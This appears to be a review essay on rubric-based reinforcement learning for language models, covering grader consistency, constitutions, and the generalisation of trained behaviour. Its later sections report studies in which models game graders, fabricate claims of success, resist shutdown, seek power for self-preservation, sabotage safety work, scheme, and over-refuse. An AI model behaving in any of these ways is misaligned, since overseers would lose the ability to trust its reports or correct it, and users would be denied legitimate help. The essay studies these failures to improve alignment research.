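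Graders were inconsistent on roughly 10% to 30% of exchanges when given two rules chosen at random, and on 40% to 80% when given all 57. Their overall verdicts agreed almost perfectly with the rule verdicts they gave in the same call, so the inconsistency came from changes in how they read the individual rules rather than from errors in combining the verdicts.

Disagreement would grow somewhat with the length of the list even if surrounding rules had no influence. Suppose that no exchange breaks any rule, but the grader mistakenly reports a violation 1% of the time for each rule. Over 57 separate calls, it will raise at least one false alarm in 44% of exchanges. If the single call has random errors at the same rate, the two procedures will disagree on 49% of exchanges with 57 rules and on only 4% with two. But random error can't explain the leniency, because it would raise violation rates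 as often as it lowered them. The rule-by-rule comparison is therefore better evidence than the steep rise in disagreement that context changes how a grader reads a rule.

Liao and colleagues didn't train a policy on either kind of verdict, so the effect on a finished model is unknown. Leniency would matter only where it led the grader to give the same verdict to responses that break a rule and responses that don't. Gunjal and colleagues got better policies when the grader read the whole rubric and gave one mark than when it judged each criterion separately. Judging criteria together therefore isn't always a mistake, though their rubrics were far shorter than 57 rules.

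### Long constitutions

Developers can have a grader apply one principle of a constitution at a time, as Bai and colleagues did by drawing a single principle for each comparison. This keeps the grader focused on that principle but leaves out exceptions stated elsewhere in the document. A grader given the whole document can apply those exceptions, but may also accept responses it would have marked as violations if given the principle alone. The choice of procedure therefore affects how strictly the same rule is applied.

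In a summary for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, Liao and colleagues suggest that part of the cause is training, because a model rewarded for following rules one by one gets little practice in reconciling them. They also expect the problem to matter more for AI agents that must obey legal codes with thousands of provisions.

The experiment used bare headings, whereas Anthropic's current constitution for Claude also gives reasons. Reasons might help a grader see that a rule still applies in an unusual case, or they might give it more grounds for making an exception. The team expects graders to have more trouble with real constitutions than with simple ones, but didn't test this.

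Ranking the rules helped only some graders. The original Model Spec has five levels of authority, and nobody can override the "root" rules at the top. When the team restored these levels, inconsistency fell for Gemma, GPT-OSS and GPT-5.6 Luna, rose for Muse-Glimmer and Claude Haiku 5.5, and didn't change significantly for Olmo. Even on a more forgiving measure, which ignores missed violations of lower-ranking rules, every grader was inconsistent on at least 20% of exchanges. Labelling a rule as absolute therefore doesn't guarantee that a grader will treat it that way, which is also a reason for doubt about the "mandatory" rubrics in K2's training.

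### Prompting, training and clearer rules

When the graders weren't told how to work through the list of rules, Gemma usually examined only those it found most suspect. Olmo and GPT-OSS usually went through them all, but sometimes focused on one and neglected the rest. Requiring a written verdict on every rule reduced inconsistency for Olmo, GPT-OSS and GPT-5.6 Luna, but increased it for Muse-Glimmer and Claude Haiku 5.5.

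Training worked better. The team rewarded Gemma when its verdict on the whole ruleset matched the one implied by its earlier verdicts on individual rules. On held-out exchanges, inconsistency fell from 70.9% to 37.5%. The trained grader changed 36.4% of its overall verdicts but only 3.7% of its verdicts on individual rules, and its reasoning about the whole ruleset grew from about 1,600 tokens to 2,200.

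This training made Gemma's verdicts more consistent, but not necessarily more accurate. If Gemma was too strict when given one rule at a time, it is now also too strict when given the whole list. Liao and colleagues say that training in the other direction, towards the verdicts on the whole ruleset, would be equally valid, and that developers should choose openly between the two.

The third remedy, RuleForge, leaves the grader alone and rewrites the rules:

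1. One model searches for exchanges on which the current rules are ambiguous.
2. A panel judges them. The panel is a single model, Gemma, prompted to read the rules with twelve different strategies of interpretation.
3. The more evenly the panel's verdicts split, the more ambiguous the rules are.
4. Another model revises the rules to reduce the worst ambiguity, with a penalty for departing from their original intent.

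The team ran this ten times and tested the two rulesets with the highest training reward. With these rulesets, 17.8% and 21.4% of new exchanges went from inconsistent to consistent, and 4.0% became inconsistent. Both rulesets had gained rules that stated priorities among the other rules and exemptions from them. The grader saw these even when it judged a single rule, so some of the improvement may come from the grader judging single rules more leniently, rather than judging exchanges more strictly overall. The team advises checking any ruleset produced this way.

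These results suggest a modest change to short rubrics like K2's, which could state how to apply rules that overlap or conflict. In K2's rubric, the rule against flattery overlaps with the rule against opening compliments, and giving reasons conflicts with avoiding self-justification. Otherwise, each grader decides how to handle these cases implicitly, and perhaps differently when the list of rules changes.

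### Paraphrased and reordered criteria

The order in which graders see responses is known to affect their verdicts. Wolfe's *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* lists this "position bias" as a standard fault, along with preferences for longer answers and for the grader's own writing. A developer can detect position bias by showing the grader each pair in both orders, then discard or average the conflicting verdicts.

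The experiment on ruleset size presented the rules in random order, which keeps any one order from determining the result but doesn't measure how much order matters. On paraphrase, Liao and colleagues cite studies that changed the form of a user's query while keeping its content. Those results may not carry over to a grader that reads the same response under a reworded rule.

A grader can give different verdicts on the same text, so a test of rewording needs a baseline for how often the verdict changes when the rule's wording stays the same. If the verdict changes in 6% of repeated calls and 7% of calls with a paraphrased rule, the rewording has very little effect. The paraphrase must also preserve the meaning. "Do not compliment the user" is broader than "Do not begin with a compliment", so a grader can be right to give different verdicts under the two rules.

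Existing rubrics could provide some of the data. For example, the RubricHub rubric on elbow injuries contains near-paraphrases, because it states the same age range in several criteria. If a grader credits one of these criteria and rejects another for the same response, it is reacting to the wording, unless the criteria differ in some other requirement.

### Supervising the judgements behind a verdict

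A grader can also reach the right verdict for bad reasons. Some graders write their own rubric for a pair of responses, say which response is better on each criterion, and then name a winner. Their training usually rewards only the choice of winner. According to *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), such a grader can pick the longer or better-styled response and then fill in the criteria to match.

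Their method, STEP-GRM, checks the intermediate judgements with a second model called a probe. The probe sees the prompt, the two responses and one criterion, but not the grader's other judgements or its choice of winner. It answers A, B or tie. The grader's reward is

R = R_out + R_crit + 0.2·R_fmt

R_out is 1 if the grader picks the right winner, R_crit is the share of criteria on which it agrees with the probe, and R_fmt rewards a well-formed answer. Suppose the grader correctly picks A and rates A better on all four of its criteria, while the probe's verdicts are A, A, B and tie. R_out is 1, but R_crit is 0.5. The grader would have received a higher reward if it had still picked A but rated B better on the third criterion and the fourth a tie.

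A second signal helps the grader choose its criteria. After the grader writes an evaluation, the system computes the probability that the same model assigns to each token when given a good reference rubric. Training then favours the tokens that the reference makes more likely. After training, the grader works without the probe or the reference.

The team tested the method on HelpSteer3, a set of comparisons with written human feedback. In the table, local accuracy concerns judgements on single criteria, and process consistency the evaluation as a whole.

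| Grader | Right winner (%) | Process consistency (%) | Local accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| After imitating sample evaluations | 72.75 | 30.18 | 58.62 |
| Then rewarded for the winner only | 74.93 | 27.43 | 54.28 |
| STEP-GRM without the probe's reward | 75.56 | 32.47 | 56.45 |
| STEP-GRM without reference rubrics | 76.15 | 28.76 | 63.37 |
| STEP-GRM | 76.68 | 35.25 | 65.75 |

Rewarding the grader only for picking the right winner made its choices more accurate but its explanations worse, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the decline. The full method improved all three scores, although about a third of its judgements on single criteria were still wrong by this measure.

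Those scores depend partly on other models. Qwen3.5-Plus turned the human feedback into the reference evaluations, and another Qwen model wrote the sample evaluations used to train the probe, so tendencies the two models share could inflate the agreement. Chen and colleagues also report that policies trained with STEP-GRM's preferences won more comparisons on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval. This suggests that the method is useful in practice, but both benchmarks use language models as judges.

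The probe, like Liao's training of Gemma, uses judgements of each criterion in isolation as the standard. This works well for a criterion such as "states the correct dose", but less well for "is thorough" if another criterion asks for brevity.

### What K2's critic learns from checkable tasks

The K2 team tried to improve its critic with a different kind of evidence. Throughout reinforcement learning, it updated the critic on K2's latest responses to tasks with checkable answers. *Kimi K2* doesn't give the details, but the critic might, for example, compare two solutions to a physics problem, and training would correct it if it preferred the wrong one.

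The team hopes that the critic will then judge essays and conversations better too. A wrong solution can be long, fluent and full of claims that it is right, so a critic that relies on these features will make mistakes that the known answers reveal. It may learn to give them less weight elsewhere. The examples also come from the current policy, so the critic sees new habits as they develop, at least on checkable tasks. Wolfe notes that graders struggle with prompts they can't solve themselves, and practice on such problems could reduce that weakness.

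But no checkable task can show the critic that a condolence note is too cold. In the HelpSteer3 experiment, rewarding only the correct choice made judgements on single criteria worse. If K2's updates also reward only the choice, its critic could become better at picking correct solutions without becoming better at applying a rubric. The comparison is loose because that experiment used much smaller models and human preferences instead of provable answers.

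*Kimi K2* offers only indirect evidence of this transfer. Its description of the method and its main results don't report the critic's accuracy before and after the updates, or include a run with a fixed critic. The most relevant result is from the creative writing part of Arena-Hard, where K2 had the highest win rate of the seven models compared, 12.2 points above Gemini 2.5 Flash in second place. On hard prompts, K2 was 5.2 points behind Claude Opus 4. Successful transfer could explain the lead in writing, but so could other parts of K2's training.

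### Expert writing as a test of the grader

Language models may be poor judges of writing even when the criteria are sensible. Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026) reports on experiments that Meta researchers described in a blog post that September. They took published computer-science papers, removed a section such as the introduction or conclusion, and had a model write a replacement of about the same length. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 wrote the replacements and also graded them against the originals, seeing each pair in both orders.

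The graders preferred the model's section to the expert's in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on which model wrote and which judged. When GPT-5.6 first wrote a rubric for the task, the model's section scored higher every time. Meta found that such rubrics tended to penalise experts for deliberate omissions and to reward breadth and smooth prose. Mahmoud and colleagues found that medical rubrics also favoured inclusion. A grader can easily apply a criterion such as "covers the main related work" literally and overlook that the principle behind it includes knowing what to omit.

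The figures don't prove that the graders were wrong. Novaknown's account includes no test in which independent readers compared the original sections with the replacements, so the expert's versions are only assumed to be better. An informal test in *on slop 1*, a post on the forum LessWrong, had a similar result. Its author compared human paragraphs with model rewrites without knowing which was which, and preferred the human text in 90% of cases, while the model grader preferred it in 5%. The disagreement is very large, but the test reflects only one reader's taste.

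To correct the rubrics, Meta's researchers collect expert passages, have a model write alternatives, and revise the instructions for generating rubrics until the expert passages score higher than the model's. They then train a writing model on the resulting rubrics and look for new weaknesses in what it writes. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) presents this as a way to help AI research agents communicate with the people they work with.

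In a preliminary trial with 52 sections from 13 papers, the experts' average lead over the model went from −4.2 points to +2.76 over seven rounds, measured on papers that weren't used to revise the instructions. Mu and colleagues had fitted weights to a ranking derived from written rules. This method starts with a ranking that places the expert above the model, and the criteria are revised until they reproduce it. The risk is that a rubric can separate the two groups by rewarding signs of human authorship unrelated to quality.

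Meta then trained Qwen3.5-27B with a larger Qwen model as the grader, and had GPT-5.6 score the results on a scale where the human text gets 10:

| Task | Before training | After training | Blind human preference, trained against untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper sections | (not given) | 9.60 | 16 to 2 |
| Stories | 2.8 | 8.2 | 19 to 1 |
| Wikipedia articles | 2.7 | 4.0 | (not given) |

The human preferences suggest that the rubrics captured something readers value. But there are only a few of them, and the 18 on paper sections came from the researchers judging versions of their own papers. The preferences also compare the trained model only with the same model before training. The score of 9.60 comes from Meta's own learned rubrics, which the team acknowledges may favour its model, so it doesn't show that the writing was nearly as good as an expert's.

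On Wikipedia articles, the trained model still scored well below GPT-5.6's 7.9. Meta attributes the gap partly to the limits of the Qwen grader used in training. If that is right, a developer who revises a rubric until one grader can use it to recognise expert writing must also check that the grader assigning the rewards can apply it.

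## Whether trained behaviour extends beyond the rubric

Even when a grader applies every principle correctly, it gives the model only a score, and the model has to learn how to behave from many of these scores. Suppose training rewards a model for admitting uncertainty in medical answers. The model may learn to do so on new medical questions, where the same criteria apply. It may also become more honest about whether its code works, although the rubric doesn't cover code. Or it may learn that graders reward admissions of uncertainty, and supply them wherever it predicts they will raise its score.

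These outcomes look the same on most tests, but they differ if the model starts to believe that graders now prefer confidence. A model that admits doubt to please graders would then stop doing so.

Moonshot AI seems to have counted on some transfer, since it wanted K2's rubric reward to improve factuality and safety, which the five published rubrics don't cover.

### One broad principle

In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic (2023) tested whether a model could learn decent behaviour from the very general idea of doing what is best for humanity, without a list of things to avoid. They used the Constitutional AI method with new sets of principles.

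The specific constitution had four principles for each of five traits: a stated desire for power, for self-preservation and for self-replication, risk-seeking, and a model's insistence on having its own identity. The general constitution had nine principles that all expressed the same idea, one of which was to choose the response that "someone who deeply loves humanity" would prefer. One comparison used the same prompts and response pairs and changed only the principles, so any difference between the resulting preference models comes from the principles.

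The test had nine sets of questions. Each question had a harmless answer and a risky one, such as agreeing that one ought to shape world politics to serve one's own goals. The specific constitution did slightly better than the general one on average, though the two were nearly equal on some traits. The general constitution did poorly on self-identity, where it favoured the harmless answer nearly 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Kundu and colleagues suggest that this trait has a weaker connection to the good of humanity. That seems right, since someone who loves humanity could be content to let an AI talk about its identity. The specific principle recorded a developer's decision that nobody could have derived from the general principle.

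The general constitution also required a model with 175 billion parameters to be effective on these traits. A preference model with 52 billion did much worse.

Both constitutions had effects outside their subject. The preference model trained on the five traits also discouraged expressions of narcissism and psychopathy, which none of its principles mentioned. The best preference model trained on the general principle, the good of humanity, identified ordinary harmful replies more accurately than one trained on human labels for harm. The first result is better evidence of transfer to unnamed qualities, because the good of humanity arguably covers ordinary harm already. But both results concern preference models, and a policy trained with a preference model that generalises won't necessarily generalise too.

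The team also trained two policies, one with rewards based on the good of humanity and the other with rewards based on principles against ordinary harm, such as toxic or illegal advice. Both also used human labels for helpfulness. Crowdworkers judged the good-for-humanity policy nearly as harmless as the other, and about as helpful. Transfer in the opposite direction was weaker. The team asked both policies how they would protect something essential for their survival. The policy trained against ordinary harm suggested secrecy, alliances and building up its own power, while the good-for-humanity policy replied that its role was to serve humanity, not to ensure its own survival.

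This comparison favours the general principle, because a quarter of the training prompts for both policies concerned traits like these, but only the good-for-humanity reward scored the answers by a standard that fits them. The policy trained with that reward may also have simply learned to disclaim all opinions, which would include disclaiming a wish for power. On yes-or-no questionnaires about its views, it answered "No" to nearly everything, including whether it would say that society should welcome immigrants. A version trained without the helpfulness labels became evasive after about 250 steps.

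Kundu and colleagues conclude that both kinds of principle are useful, but warn that a general one can lead to unpredictable failures. A general principle also leaves the interpretation to the model. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), which analyses the experiment using legal theory, points out that the model fills in the meaning of "good for humanity" from its training data, and that the resulting bias is hard to detect before release.

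### The dispute over judgement and rules

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes two broad ways to guide a model: teaching it clear rules and decision procedures, or cultivating its judgement. Anthropic mostly chose judgement. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that to cope with new situations, models must be able to "generalize and apply broad principles rather than mechanically follow specific rules". The constitution attributes most foreseeable failures to harmful values, limited knowledge, or a lack of the wisdom to turn good values into good actions.

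K2's Initial Praise rule can remove "Good question!" from the start of a reply, but if the model has a general tendency to please, it will still show it in other ways. A model may also learn something broader than the rule. If training penalises "I might be wrong", the text of the rule doesn't determine whether the model will only drop the phrase or start to sound sure of everything.

The main argument for rules is that they require less trust. Outsiders can predict what a rule requires and check whether a model has broken it, while a developer who relies on judgement has to know that the judgement is good, which is difficult to establish. Firm rules are also harder for a persuasive user to argue against. Rules can record decisions that don't follow from any general value, as the self-identity result shows. When a single mistake would be catastrophic, predictability may matter more than a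 better answer in an occasional unusual case.

According to TechInformed, Anthropic still keeps "hard constraints" for especially high-stakes behaviour. It may also give Claude detailed guidelines on subjects such as medical advice. Anthropic wants these guidelines to take priority over general helpfulness but never to conflict with the constitution as a whole. So the practical disagreement is about how many rules to have, and whether to follow a rule or its purpose when the two conflict. K2's published rubrics leave the critic to decide the second question.

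Neither side's argument says much about how reinforcement learning on written criteria actually generalises. For that one has to train a model and look.

### Training on beneficial traits

OpenAI did this on a large scale in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026). The researchers chose 15 traits, including truthfulness, openness to correction, fairness and caution about irreversible harm. A language model wrote realistic conversations that put each trait under pressure in 12 domains, including health, law, engineering and creative writing.

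Each conversation came with its own written rubric, which mixed values with prohibitions. In one example, a user is drafting a blog post about turmeric for Crohn's disease and can't find a clinical trial that the model cited earlier. The rubric rewards a response that clearly retracts the claim, invents no citations, summarises the real evidence with suitable caution and offers only claims the user can check. Jagadeesh and colleagues don't name the model that graded the responses during training, or explain how they converted its verdicts into a number.

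The team replaced 5% of an ordinary reinforcement learning mixture with these conversations and compared the result with a baseline that had the same starting point and compute. On new conversations about seven of the trained traits, judged by the same criteria as in training, the average score rose from 0.406 to 0.607.

The researchers then compared the trained model with the baseline on 53 evaluations that other people, or other teams at OpenAI, had built for different purposes. These covered topics including deception, reward hacking, harmful advice and health. The trained model did better on 44 of them. After a correction for the number of tests, 30 of the gains and 3 of the losses were statistically significant.

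Another run limited the new conversations to health and tested the model on other subjects. The table also shows the 16 of the 53 evaluations that used data from real users.

| Training conversations | Evaluations | Improved | Mean change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All domains | 53 | 44 | +9.1 |
| All domains, real-user data only | 16 | 14 | +3.6 |
| Health only | 19 (non-health) | 17 | +11.3 |

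The health-only model's score for avoiding reward hacking on impossible programming tasks rose from 0.136 to 0.400. Conversely, a model trained on the beneficial traits without any health or science conversations improved on health and mental-health evaluations, some of which used rubrics written by physicians.

For its best control, the team trained another model on the same conversations but rewarded it for general helpfulness and instruction following. That model showed no significant improvement on any of ten representative evaluations, while the model rewarded for beneficial traits improved significantly on seven. The effect therefore depended on what the criteria rewarded, and exposure to difficult conversations alone didn't produce it.

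It is less clear that the model improved on qualities the rubrics never named. The trained traits include truthfulness and keeping to the rules that make a task legitimate, so lying to a user or cheating on a coding test violates a named trait in a new setting. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluations may share underlying behaviour with the trained traits, and regard this as part of their hypothesis. Their experiments withheld domains and test formats from training, but the main training set covered all 15 traits. The results therefore show that a trait can carry over from medicine to programming, but not that training on truthfulness makes a model fairer.

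Some of the gain comes from refusing more often. Refusals rose from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment evaluations, and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday conversations. On prompts that both models answered, the trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations, by an average of 0.110 on a scale from 0 to 1.

But seven of those 20 are the team's own tests of the trained traits, and their average gain is about 0.20, compared with about 0.06 for the other 13. On the tests of scheming and of deception in the model's reasoning, almost no gain remains (+0.002 and −0.003). These figures may understate the gain, because excluding refusals also excludes cases where refusing was the right response. Still, the gain in how the model answers outside its training set looks much smaller than the headline figure.

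The improvement on programming tasks also depends on the measure used. In a separate check of whether a monitor could catch misbehaviour, the model trained on all domains cheated on impossible coding tasks in 47.3% of cases, compared with 49.7% for the baseline. Scheming in the same check fell much further, from 68.0% to 39.4%.

A model may also behave better when it recognises a test. In response, the team points to the real-user data, on which 14 of 16 evaluations improved, so artificial prompts are unlikely to explain the whole result. But the mean gain on those 16 was 3.6 points, which implies a mean gain of about 11.5 on the other 37. The difference could come from the subjects of the evaluations or from how much room for improvement the baseline left. It could also arise if some of the better behaviour appeared only under test conditions.

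The team hypothesises that training on medical honesty affects programming because it shifts broad tendencies in the model's character, which show up in many different tests. They looked for such tendencies in the scores of 13 OpenAI models on 33 evaluations. The average correlation between two evaluations was low, at 0.107, but above the near-zero value expected by chance. A single underlying factor explained 28.2% of the variation, compared with 15% to 21% expected by chance. The evaluations therefore have some common structure, but they are far from measuring a single thing called alignment.

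The trained model was also harder to corrupt. Instructions to act as a careless medical adviser lowered the baseline's average score on five health and mental-health evaluations by 0.251, and the trained model's by 0.119. Instructions to be a careful adviser helped both about equally. In another test, the team trained models to give bad medical advice. A model that had already gone through beneficial-trait training then lost 0.08 on a general test of misalignment, while a model without that training lost 0.36. The second model had undergone no reinforcement learning at all, so the resistance may come from reinforcement learning in general.

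### Claude and 205 rules

Semafor's *Anthropic’s AI ‘constitution’ shows early promise in regulating models’ behavior, researchers say* (March 2026) reported that researchers had broken Anthropic's constitution into 205 rules and tested released Claude models against them. Newer models, which had been trained on the constitution, were much less likely to break the rules than older ones, though Claude still occasionally used fabricated data. Some rules also conflicted. For example, if an operator (a business that builds on Claude) tells Claude to lie, Claude must break either the rule on honesty or the rule on following operators.

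The trend is encouraging for Anthropic, but it can't show what rubric rewards contributed. Newer models usually differ from older ones in size, data and every stage of training, so they might break fewer rules even without a constitution. Anthropic uses the constitution both to produce training texts and to rank responses, and only the ranking resembles a rubric reward. Shany complains in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* that the constitution gives little context on how it is used in training, so outsiders can't separate the effects of the two uses. The test's rules also come from the constitution the models trained on, so at best the test shows that Claude follows that constitution on new prompts.

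Training on texts about good behaviour can itself affect how a model behaves, though the evidence is mixed. Jagadeesh and colleagues cite *Teaching Claude Why*, an Anthropic study from May 2026, which found that documents explaining the reasons for good conduct improved behaviour in new situations more than demonstrations did, and that some of the benefit survived later reinforcement learning. This supports Anthropic's case for giving reasons. By contrast, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* found limited effects from training a model on documents about aligned or misaligned AI before its final stages of training. The misaligned documents had some effect on tests that resembled them, but it tended to disappear after training in reasoning. On more realistic tests, the choice of documents made little difference.

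To isolate the effect of the reward, Anthropic would have to train two copies of the same model on the same texts and use the constitution to rank responses for only one of them.

### When exploits spread

Bad behaviour can generalise too. In emergent misalignment, a model learns one narrow kind of misconduct, such as writing insecure code, and then misbehaves in unrelated ways. If reward hacking has this effect, a model that learns to fool its grader when writing essays may also misbehave in other tasks.

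In *School of Reward Hacks*, Taylor, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained models to imitate an assistant that exploits the way it is graded. In each example, a user sets a harmless task, such as a poem or a short function, and says how they will grade it. The assistant then gives a poor answer that exploits the stated method. The trained models went on to exploit graders in new settings, and GPT-4.1 also misbehaved in ways unrelated to grading, such as trying to avoid being shut down. Some of the grading methods were written criteria and others were program tests, but the models learned by imitation and received no reward from a grader. The experiment therefore shows what may follow once a model has learned to exploit graders, but leaves open whether training on a rubric would teach it to do so.

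Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, November 2025) used rewards to train models. The team first trained the models on texts that described ways to exploit rewards, then placed them in programming environments where such exploits worked. According to a summary by Jagadeesh and colleagues, the models reliably learned to cheat, and at about the same point in training they began to misbehave in other ways, including trying to sabotage safety work. Tests determined the reward in these environments, so no written rubric was involved.

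Writing "very young babies need extra caution" where the rubric called for specific advice is much less like cheating than the programming exploits are. The sentence is true, and the policy hasn't seen the rubric, so it cannot detect that the credit is undeserved. Self-certification, in which a policy fabricates claims of success, is closer to the programming exploits. An example is the physics answer that falsely claimed to be 7,000 words long. One might therefore expect self-certification to spread further than vagueness.

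Some indirect evidence supports this guess. In inoculation prompting, researchers tell the model to misbehave during training, and it is then less likely to misbehave later without being told to. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that a similar step reduced the wider misalignment that followed from reward hacking. In such experiments, the exploit can stay the same while only the prompt's permission for it changes, and this seems to affect what else the model learns.

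If that is right, the damage from a rubric exploit would depend partly on whether the policy can infer that its developers would object. The published studies haven't tested this with rubric rewards. CHERRL's self-praising policies would suit such a test because researchers know what the bias was and when the exploit began.

### Behaviour that follows the grader

A model that doesn't cheat can still do the right thing only because it expects to be rewarded. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour, good or bad, depends on what it believes its grader prefers. In one of their examples, a user asks a late training checkpoint for a random odd number, but some stray text mentions a grader that rewards even numbers. The model reasons about the grader and answers 4.

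Telling a model in the prompt what its grader likes isn't a reliable test, because the model may not believe it. The team, from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, changed the model's beliefs through training instead:

1. They choose two options that exclude each other and don't matter much, such as two ways of writing a loop in Python: a list comprehension and a for-loop.
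2. They write fictional articles and textbook passages in which the grader prefers comprehensions and some other authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, prefers for-loops.
3. They train one copy of the model on these documents, and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped.
4. Both copies then do the same programming tasks, and the team counts how often each uses comprehensions.

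The measure is

grader gap = rate(grader prefers f, other prefers not-f) − rate(grader prefers not-f, other prefers f)

where f is the feature, here a comprehension, and "rate" is how often the model's output shows it. If one copy uses comprehensions 70% of the time and the other 20%, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour. A gap near zero means that the two authorities pull equally hard, or that neither has any influence.

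The opposing authority helps rule out other explanations for the model's behaviour. If the documents included only the graders' preference for comprehensions and the model began to write more of them, it might have inferred that users like them too, or the mention of comprehensions might have been enough to increase their use. When the preferences conflict, the model has to choose which one to satisfy.

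The team applied this to checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The grader gap grew as training went on, while the gaps between other pairs of authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, stayed small. So reinforcement learning made the model more responsive to graders in particular, not to authority in general.

The same thing happened with honesty. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain tool, then finds that it can't finish the task without it. Whether the late checkpoint kept its promise depended heavily on whether it had learned from the documents that graders reward honesty or that they reward completed tasks. This made much less difference to the early checkpoint. A second test, about falsifying regulatory logs, showed the same pattern.

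The team checked the method on models whose dispositions they already knew. Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to exploit rewards, and its average gap on comprehensions was 86 points, against 33 for the ordinary version. A reward-hacking version of Kimi K2.5 changed much less, which fits Redwood's impression that it had learned the habit less deeply. The team also trained three models to flatter the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership, and on short Python tasks each model showed the largest gap in favour of the party it was trained to flatter.

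These results don't apply directly to written rubrics, because the graders in the fictional documents reward verifiable results and the o3 run was about capabilities. Rubric rewards could have a weaker effect, because satisfying many different criteria is less like pleasing a single grader. They could also have a stronger effect, because Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments suggested that much of what a policy learns from rubric rewards is what the grader will look for, which gives it practice at modelling a grader.

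Reward-seeking also makes OpenAI's other result harder to interpret. A model that behaves well in order to satisfy graders should do well on deception benchmarks, since it will usually predict that they reward honesty. The improvements on 44 of 53 evaluations could therefore reflect either better values or better predictions of what graders reward, and so could the smaller gains on real-user data. One could test this by training two copies of the beneficial-trait model on opposite beliefs about graders. If honesty hardly differed between the copies, the case for better values would be much stronger. The accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), suggests that the method could also measure other dispositions when a model's awareness of being tested would make an ordinary test unreliable.

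### An experiment with withheld criteria

None of these studies trains a policy on one set of values and scores it on another, which would be the obvious test of whether it learns more than its rubric. They also do not compare rubrics with and without prohibitions.

A few studies come close to testing whether trained behaviour extends beyond the rubric. Kundu and colleagues trained a preference model on five traits and tested it on others, but that model scores responses rather than writing them. *C3AI* (2025) trained a model on 15 of 58 principles from Anthropic's constitution. The other 43 could serve as a test, though not a very demanding one if many of them overlap with the 15, which include "Harm Reduction" and "Non-Aggression". Rubric Dropout hides criteria for a single training step, but the policy is usually trained on them later.

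OpenAI's 15 traits would be good material. One could split them into two halves, A and B, and train four policies from the same model on the same conversations:

| Policy | What the reward covers |
|---|---|
| A | The values in half A |
| A with prohibitions | The same, plus bans on known exploits |
| B | The values in half B |
| Control | General helpfulness |

Every policy is then scored on half B, on new prompts and by graders that took no part in training. Scores on half A show whether training worked at all. The amount of transfer is

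T = (gain on B from training on A − gain of the control) / (gain on B from training on B − gain of the control)

Suppose the original model scores 40 on half B, the control scores 43, the policy trained on A scores 48 and the policy trained on B scores 60. T is then (8 − 3)/(20 − 3), or about 0.29, so training on A produced a little under a third of the improvement, beyond the control's, that training on B produced. A value near 0 would mean that the policy learned only what the rubric covered, and a value near 1 would mean that it hardly mattered which values the rubric contained.

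T depends heavily on how the traits are split. Truthfulness and openness about one's own uncertainty are nearly the same quality, so placing them in different halves would produce transfer almost by definition. Truthfulness and fairness are less alike. It would be best to repeat the experiment with several splits and report T separately for pairs of traits that people judge to be unrelated. T will also rise without any change in values if training on A makes answers longer and the criteria in B mostly reward including more content, so half B needs plenty of criteria that a response can fail by saying too much.

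The policy with prohibitions would test what both sides of the rules debate have so far argued from intuition. Bans might raise T by blocking easy ways to score well without real improvement. They might also lower it if the policy learns to be too cautious. K2's two prescriptive rubrics and its ban on hedging would be a natural choice. The test would then also check whether the model still gives reasons when a user needs them and still expresses doubt on questions it tends to get wrong.

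A high T could still come from a policy that has learned to predict what graders reward. To test for this, the last step would be to take the policy trained on A and give two copies opposite beliefs about whether graders reward the values in B. If the copy that believes they do scores higher on B, the policy has learned to do what it thinks graders reward, and it may not keep behaving well when it expects no grading.
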